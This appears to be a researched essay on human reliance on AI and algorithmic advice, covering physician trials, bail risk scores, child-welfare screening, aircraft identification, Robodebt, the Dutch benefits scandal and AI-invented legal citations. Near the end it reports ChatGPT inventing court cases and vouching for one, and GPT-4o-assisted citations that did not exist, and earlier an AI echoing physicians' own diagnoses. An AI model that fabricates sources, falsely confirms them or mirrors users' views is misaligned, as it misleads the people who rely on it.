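The update raises the AI's accuracy from 86% to 90.8%, but the accuracy of the final decisions falls from 91% to 87.8%. The doctor's habit used to correct the AI's main weakness, but now it leads the doctor to discard some of the AI's best answers. The new AI also makes more mistakes on larger lumps, where the doctor has learned not to check. In 2019 Bansal and colleagues described this as a tradeoff between an update's performance and its compatibility with what users have learned.

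Experience corrects such habits slowly. If the old version was right in 190 of 200 cases and the new one is right in 17 of its first 20, their combined accuracy is still 94%. The new version's own accuracy so far is 85%, but with only 20 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. Unless the hospital tests both versions on the same past cases, the doctor has to rely on either the old version's long record or the new version's very short one.

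Distrust can go out of date in the same way. A doctor who learned to ignore alerts from Epic's first sepsis model had good reason to, but after an upgrade the same habit would mean ignoring a much more accurate model.

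## What trials show about doctors who use AI advice

Many experiments on AI advice use students or online volunteers, who may follow a wrong answer because they know too little to question it. If expertise protects against this, doctors should do better, and researchers have tested them more thoroughly than any other profession.

Trials of doctors who use AI advice address three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether doctors make better decisions on average with AI than without it. The second is whether they reject the AI's errors, which relative self-reliance (RSR) measures. The third is whether they accept the AI's advice when it is right and they are wrong, which relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures. An AI can improve doctors' average results even if they accept most of its errors, provided it makes few of them.

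### Planted errors and trained physicians

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether training in AI protects doctors from AI's mistakes. *NEJM AI* published their trial in 2026, and the figures here come from the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically.

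Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in then scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

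Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group got good advice in half of its cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second group's accuracy on the other three cases was about 29 percentage points lower than the first group's. The physicians in the second group probably still got more than half of those three cases right. Some of them may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

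The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm from wrong advice, not the net effect of having an adviser. It also had no untrained group, so the result doesn't show that training is useless. The physicians might have done even worse without the course. A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether prompting physicians to be careful would help.

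*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another trial in Pakistan, which did include a group without AI. In it, 58 physicians trained to use AI completed a similar test. Those with a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Physicians with ordinary AI advice scored 84.9% in the first trial, so the two tests were probably not equally hard. Comparing the 42.6% with the first trial's 73.3% therefore doesn't reliably show whether advice with errors in half the cases is better than none.

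Wrong advice from people can mislead doctors in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI.

### How far experience protects

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared how 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

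| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right grade, but they still got fewer than half right.

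Confidence may explain some of the difference, because people who doubt their own judgement have more reason to follow the AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own grading skill at two.

The table doesn't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused, because the radiologists never graded the mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 12 images may have been difficult anyway.

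The error rate is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to hospitals. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use. At that rate, the figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced ones. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded the same way, overall accuracy would be about 77% and 80%. The experiment therefore exaggerates how much harm such errors would do on average.

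It may also underestimate how often doctors would accept any one error. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion every few cases has more reason to stay alert than one who sees one a month. But no patient depended on these readings, so radiologists might be more careful in a real clinic.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, by Taib and colleagues, describes a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader caught 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers apparently treated the lack of a prompt as evidence that the image was clear. The size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment had only ten readers and an unusually large number of AI errors.

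Comparing aided decisions with unaided ones is important because doctors and AI systems can make the same mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half.

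When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. The advice can therefore account for only about 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant.

The AI helped the doctors overall. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without AI weren't allowed to look anything up, so the benefit over a doctor with ordinary references may be smaller. The company that makes the system is among the researchers' listed affiliations.

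### A better adviser that barely helped

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) made the opposite failure well known. In the trial, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading model, as well as their usual references, while the others had only the references.

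Graders scored the physicians' reasoning, final diagnoses and proposed next steps. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a moderate one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial didn't measure whether doctors reject good advice, though many people took its result as evidence that they do. The researchers had carefully developed the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the physicians wrote their own questions. More than a quarter of the physicians had used a language model once or never. Some physicians may have ignored a good answer, but others may never have received one. GPT-4's 92% is a score for a detailed written analysis, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly.

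Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to solve the problem by changing how physicians used the model. They tested 70 physicians in late 2024 and early 2025, using the same cases and scoring system. Their customised version of GPT-4 listed where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised each diagnosis. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

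Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI answered first, and 82% when they answered first and could then revise using the AI's answer. Before seeing the AI's answer, the second group scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI. Some of the second group's improvement could have come from a second chance to think, but the first group did at least as well without one.

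Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to their design, since the AI alone did about equally well in both. That is plausible, but the later physicians also had more experience with AI, and a facilitator showed them how to paste the whole case into the system, which may have prevented some of the poor questions that physicians could have asked in 2024.

The researchers also compared the second group's answers before and after the AI's advice. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The rises totaled 102 points and the falls 13. The falls don't necessarily mean that the AI was wrong, because a physician can also misread good advice or second-guess a good answer.

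Years of experience made no significant difference to the physicians' overall scores. This doesn't contradict the mammography results, because an overall score combines the benefits of good advice with the harm from bad advice, and experience could affect the two differently.

When the physician answered first, the AI often repeated the physician's ideas, even though it was supposed to analyse the case independently. Its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 cases where the physician went first, compared with 3% of 29 cases where the AI went first. The AI's agreement therefore adds little support to the physician's diagnosis when the physician goes first.

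### Good suggestions that doctors left out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, studied treatment plans instead of diagnoses. They based 100 cases on real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists and other physicians then rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. In a later version of the study, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool for the other two.

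The generalists wrote modestly better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below leading models working alone. Some who had access didn't use it, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case. Doctors who used AI wrote much better plans than those who didn't, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the doctors chose whether to use it.

The chat records provide more direct evidence than the 2024 trial could that doctors relied too little on AI advice. GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the doctor then left out of the plan. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and the AI's contribution.

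This would have required no skill at telling good suggestions from bad ones. A doctor who disagrees with an AI about a diagnosis usually has to choose between the two answers, but a plan can include ideas from both. But the scoring probably favoured these longer, combined plans, because it ignored financial costs and often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Doctors may have left out some follow-up advice because it seemed too obvious to write down.

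Omissions were also the AI systems' main weakness. Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A missing test is harder for a doctor to catch than a dangerous drug recommendation, because the test never appears on the screen. Breast-screening readers had a similar problem when they overlooked cancers that the AI hadn't marked. But taking no action had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the systems.

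Doctors have more to gain from AI advice now than in 2024. In October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison of physicians with MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents like a panel of doctors. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

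The comparison leaves out the specialists and teams who would usually handle the hardest cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it also didn't establish whether patients would do better. For the three questions here, the comparison's main limitation is that it tested the AI against doctors rather than testing doctors who used the AI, so it shows the potential gain from the AI's advice but not how much of that gain doctors would get.

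A rough calculation can assume that the AI and the physician make independent errors on the hard cases. In 100 such cases, both would be right in about 30, only the AI in 53, and only the physician in 6. A physician who accepted 60% of the useful corrections and kept 60% of the right answers that the AI contradicted would get about 65 cases right, compared with 36 for the physician alone and 83 for the AI alone. Even a physician who resisted every wrong correction would have to accept almost nine in ten of the right ones to beat the AI.

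Most of these trials suggest that AI helps doctors on average, which is broadly consistent with the wider literature. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2026 reviews in which clinicians with language models outperformed those without them on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied greatly, and the reviews found a substantial risk that successful trials were more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones.

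### When the AI's errors become rare

As an AI improves, its errors matter less on average and doctors' failure to use its advice matters more. Suppose a doctor is right in 750 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and makes errors independently of the AI. The doctor accepts 60% of useful corrections and keeps 60% of their right answers when the AI is wrong. Both rates are slightly below the roughly 64% that the dermatology physicians achieved in the citation experiment.

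| Accuracy of the AI alone | Useful corrections rejected | Right answers given up | Accuracy of the doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 90 | 76.5% |
| 85% | 85 | 45 | 83.3% |
| 95% | 95 | 15 | 87.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 3 | 89.6% |

With the weakest AI, the doctor gets more cases wrong by accepting its errors than by rejecting its corrections, but the two together still outperform either alone. With the strongest AI, the doctor gets only 3 cases wrong by accepting its errors and 99 by rejecting its corrections. The doctor makes better decisions than before but is now the main source of error.

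In practice the doctor's habits would probably change too. Suppose that with the 99% system, the doctor accepts 95% of useful corrections but keeps only 10% of their own right answers when the AI disputes them. The doctor's accuracy rises to 97.8%, so the extra trust is justified. But the AI makes 10 errors in the 1,000 cases, and the doctor now catches fewer than one of them on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. If one could kill a patient, a separate check may be worth adding despite the doctor's excellent average accuracy.

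Rare errors are also hard to study. With the 99% system, only 7 or 8 cases in 1,000 would show whether a doctor sticks with a right answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Researchers therefore plant errors in the advice, as Qazi's and Dratsch's teams did. Such experiments can show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but they can't measure how often doctors accept errors when the AI is almost always right.

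Large trials in real clinics measure the combined effect instead. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the screening may have missed, were no more common with AI.

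This result is compatible with the experiment in which readers overlooked cancers that the AI had missed. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If the lack of a prompt makes readers 32 percentage points less likely to find those 10, they miss about 3 more cancers. But if the AI's prompts make readers just 4 points more likely to find the other 90, they find almost 4 more. The trial shows only that any harm from the AI's errors didn't outweigh the benefits, not that the radiologists were good at catching those errors. It also hasn't shown whether the extra detections reduce deaths.

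Doctors may also become less able to catch errors as they get used to AI help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop. If the doctors did lose some skill, anyone judging them by their experience before AI would overestimate how well they could now check its advice.

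## How judges, officials and military officers use AI advice

In the experiments with doctors, nobody got into trouble for overruling the AI. But public officials work under rules and targets, and they answer to supervisors, courts and ministers. A benefits officer may stop a payment that a computer flagged without believing the flag, simply because anyone who overrides a flag has to explain why and takes the blame if the claim turns out to be fraudulent.

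Suppose that overriding a correct flag costs the officer an amount a in trouble at work, and following a wrong one costs b. If p is the chance that the flag is right, following it is the safer choice for the officer whenever

p × a > (1 − p) × b, or p > b ÷ (a + b)

If both mistakes are equally bad for the officer, the threshold for following a flag is a 50% chance that it is correct. If overriding a correct flag is ten times as bad for the officer as following a wrong one, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. An officer with perfectly calibrated trust would then stop a payment even when the flag has an 85% chance of being wrong. A fairer division of blame could change this, but better information about the system wouldn't. Better information is the right remedy for an officer who follows the same flags because they seem reliable. The two officers make identical decisions, so researchers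 can't distinguish them by counting overrides.

Public decisions are also harder to mark as right or wrong than medical diagnoses. A laboratory can settle whether a lump was cancer, but there is no comparable test for whether a judge's sentence was just.

### Dutch civil servants and stereotypes

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023 on whether people follow algorithms automatically, or mainly when the advice fits a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, 605 people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Again, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm, but they were more likely to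 accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither tendency. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may differ from the public in other ways, and the stereotype effect in the second experiment could have been a chance result. Also, because the comparison was between an algorithm and an expert, people who trusted both too much would look unbiased.

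### A randomised trial of risk scores in Wisconsin

After an arrest, an American judge sets the terms on which the person can go free before trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA is a simple formula that adds up points for age and criminal history, though public debate often treats such scores as AI. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the points appear to come from an ordinary statistical model, with the weights rounded to whole numbers.

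*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of such a score in real courts, which ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Court employees calculated the score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could order cash bail or accept a "signature bond", a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

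*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of them, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, but did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate.

Accuracy is hard to measure here because a court never learns how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, just as the loan officer never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Random assignment gets around this because the two groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would commit a new crime after a signature bond. If fewer people commit new crimes after signature bonds in one group, the judge must have ordered cash bail for more of the people who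 would have done so. The early data from Imai and colleagues illustrate this method.

| | Judge had no score (943 cases) | Judge had the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the score, the share of signature bonds that ended badly was 1.1 percentage points lower and the share that ended well was 0.7 points higher. Together, these differences amount to an improvement of less than 2 points in the judge's accuracy, which is small enough to be due to chance. Imai and colleagues also found signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky, so the small average effect could combine changes in opposite directions.

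The judge had good reason not to follow the PSA every time. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that doing so would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Llama 3, an older language model that they gave the same information, was also harsher than the judge. However, they found no evidence that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override. The results are interim and come from a single county. They also depend on a value judgement, because the judge's decisions were clearly better overall than the PSA's only if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data didn't favour either.

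A small effect seems to be typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on decisions about bail and sentences, and that judges often override them. This may be partly because the scores aren't very good. In one review they cite, the AUROC of six pretrial scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, not much better than that of Epic's first sepsis model in outside tests. Researchers have since run a separate randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to look for ways to improve the PSA.

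Judges also override scores unevenly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises earlier research which found that judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and that judges were more likely to override a low or moderate score if the defendant was black. The same score therefore had different consequences for different people, which an average override rate wouldn't reveal.

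### When overriding a score is a mistake

The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in which judges had overridden an algorithm's recommendation. In these cases, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

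A more powerful predictor could offer larger gains. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning system on bail cases from New York City, where judges must by law consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. In their simulation, judges who followed the system could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. No judge used the system, so these figures estimate what following it could achieve.

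These findings don't contradict the Wisconsin trial, which involved different predictors and courts. They fit the earlier calculation, in which the right response to a disagreement depends on how accurate each party is in the cases where they differ. An official who overrides 30% of recommendations could be correcting bad recommendations or rejecting good ones.

Judges sometimes override a risk score for reasons other than the defendant's risk of reoffending. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that judges saw before sentencing. Young defendants tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more often. But many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, and they often gave young defendants shorter sentences than the score implied. If judges had followed the score strictly, imprisonment would have fallen overall, but young defendants would have received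 longer sentences.

A judge who does this may fully agree with the score's prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about child protection, where an official can trust a score as a measure of risk but decide that something else matters more in a particular case. A metric such as RAIR would count both kinds of override as under-reliance.

The objection is right, but it doesn't excuse every override. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance despite a 60% risk of another offence is making a value judgement, which accuracy figures can't refute. But if the judge thinks the 19-year-old won't offend again, that is a prediction, and a court can compare such predictions with what happens. Where the law already settles which values count, as New York's bail law largely did, judges can justify fewer overrides as value judgements.

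### Child-welfare workers and miscalculated scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a very high risk that the county would have to remove a child from their home, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

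For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into the model, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Researchers could hardly have run this as an experiment, because they would have had to deliberately show workers wrong scores in real cases of suspected abuse.

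The workers often overruled the tool. They investigated only 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. These seem to have been good choices, since more than half of the underestimated cases in that range led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the others.

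The workers may not have recognised the wrong scores as errors. They could hear the caller and look up the family's correct records, so someone who paid little attention to the score would have made similar decisions. But they hadn't ignored the tool entirely. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that met the standard for a mandatory investigation, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

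The approval rule could also explain part of the pattern. Workers needed permission to close a high-scoring case but not to investigate a low-scoring one, so they could override a score that was too low more easily than one that was too high. Fear of missing an abused child would also make them more inclined to investigate. Either the rule or the fear could make workers look better at spotting underestimates than overestimates, even if their beliefs about the tool were equally accurate in both cases.

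Still, workers closed about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, so they could resist the pressure. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still see the original records and had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. They ask whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well. Detection fell among Polish colonoscopists after AI was introduced, which is a reason to take that question seriously.

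### Identifying aircraft with an AI's help

Most of the experimental evidence on military decisions comes from a simple task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy's. After giving a first answer, participants usually got a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

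People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after advice from an AI, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to beginners' overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may not know enough to recognise its limits.

The curve combines switches to right and wrong answers, though, so it shows reliance without showing whether people relied on the AI too much. People with moderate knowledge could have made more useful corrections as well as more mistakes. There is also little evidence about the most knowledgeable people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The participants were ordinary members of the public, and their answers had no consequences.

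In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. In only those easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

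The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds. They suggest that military education helps. That is possible, but people who choose and get into West Point may also have been different from the start. The cadets also had more time to get used to AI, because they took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance in both groups, but their data cast doubt on this. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and the design gave AI advice in four ninths of all rounds, so cadets should have received advice in about 524 easier rounds. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it apparently includes those in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer,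 and a cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it isn't rejecting advice.

Kahn and colleagues told some participants that their adviser, whether AI or human, had "undergone extensive testing and training", and told others that it was still being tested. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds with the tested adviser and 4.6% with the untested one, while the public switched at nearly the same rate with both (11.7% and 11.4%). The researchers see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Though real test results would be an excellent reason for trust, the cadets were responding to a sentence about testing that a supplier could write about any system.

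Three accidents with older automated systems illustrate the difference between an individual's judgement and an organisation's. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, errors in the automated identification system of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

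A Patriot operator who followed that practice may not have particularly trusted the system. Kahn and colleagues note that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders who wrote them are at fault. Training operators to be more sceptical would help little if their orders stayed the same.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI, though it is often cited as an example of AI gone wrong. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. In the central step, a computer divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

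Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months of work and then had no job for six months. The calculation would assign them an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had earned nothing and correctly claimed benefits. The computer would treat those benefits as an overpayment, and they would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The error was predictable for anyone with an irregular income, including many people who claim unemployment benefits.

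In 2021 a Federal Court judge approving a settlement said the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

The commission's evidence shows that many officials had reason to know the scheme was flawed. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal to ministers nonetheless indicated that no new legislation was needed and promised large savings. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she had warned her superiors in 2017 that the scheme was claiming money people didn't owe. Tribunal members ruled against the method in individual cases, but the department didn't appeal. An appeal would have risked a public ruling against the whole scheme.

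Savings targets and the consequences of admitting a mistake better explain why the scheme continued after these warnings. Misplaced trust can't explain it, though some officials may have sincerely believed in the calculation. Training staff on the limits of algorithms would have addressed neither the targets nor the consequences. The design had also removed most of the human checks, so a sceptical officer had few opportunities to stop a false debt.

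### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a machine-learning system, but much of the harm came from the tax authority's strict reading of the law. For years, the authority demanded that parents repay benefits, often because of small errors such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the fees. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of the costs could owe the entire year's benefit. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

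From 2013 the authority also used a model that learned from past cases to pick out applications with a high risk of error or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, a use of nationality that the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they got no information about why an application had scored highly. They were formally overseeing the system, as laws on AI increasingly require, but could not check its reasoning.

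An unexplained high fraud score is a purely indirect signal. An official who sees one may look harder for mistakes, find a missing signature and conclude that the model was right. A similar search might have found mistakes in many low-scoring applications, but nobody did one. The official's experience would therefore seem to confirm the model even if the model were no better than chance at finding fraud.

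A better model would not have changed the repayment rule, which turned a small error into a ruinous debt whether officials found it through a model, a tip-off or a random check. In some of the best-known cases, the authority's anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of hundreds of families without using an algorithm, because the families used the same childcare agency.

Belief and pressure both played a part. The parliamentary committee that questioned those responsible heard that anti-fraud work was based on the assumption that about 80% of the people under investigation were guilty. Politicians had demanded a tougher approach after a fraud by organised gangs became public in 2013. According to Amnesty, the recovered money was also supposed to cover the cost of the anti-fraud work, which gave the authority a reason to keep demanding repayment. The country's highest administrative court upheld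 the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019, so officials who doubted that reading had no legal backing at the time. The committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed parliament, ministers and judges as well as the tax authority.

### Invented citations in court

Little research examines how judges respond to advice from language models. Most experiments have instead put the model in the judge's place. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the materials from earlier experiments with human judges. The model followed the law more closely than the judges had, and its decisions resembled those of students who had taken the same test. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated a different experiment with GPT-5 and found that, like human judges, it did not favour the more sympathetic party. Neither paper shows how a judge would use such a model's recommendation.

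Court records offer some evidence, mostly about failures. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief that cited six decisions invented by ChatGPT. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. He told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. His mistake was to believe it, and a few minutes with a legal database would have corrected that. But after the other side and the court questioned the cases, he and a colleague stood by them. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith by doing so and imposed a fine of 5,000 dollars. Fear of embarrassment is a more likely explanation for their standing by the cases than trust in ChatGPT.

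Ignorance is a weaker explanation for more recent cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, had recorded more than 500 by the end of 2025, long after *Mata* had made the problem famous. Many lawyers must have known about the risk and still not checked their citations. Deadlines may be one reason. Another may be that an invented citation has the right format, plausible names and a date, so nothing about it prompts a check. In the experiments on citations, too, people tended to check what they already distrusted.

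Invented or garbled material has also reached judges' own orders. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because the order, which the husband's lawyer had drafted, relied on cases that didn't exist. The same year, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft. Both said the orders had gone out before the usual review.

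The Georgia judge trusted a lawyer, and the federal judges trusted their staff and their own office procedures. None of them seems to have decided to trust an AI. Judges sign many documents that others have drafted, and they can't look up every citation themselves. Teaching judges how reliable language models are would help only if they knew that someone had used one. Requiring somebody to look up every citation before an order goes out would catch the error wherever it came from.

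### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The same thing can happen when officials buy advice. In 2025 the Australian employment department published a review it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that didn't exist. In October the department published a corrected version, with 127 references instead of 141 and a disclosure that Deloitte had used GPT-4o to prepare it. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

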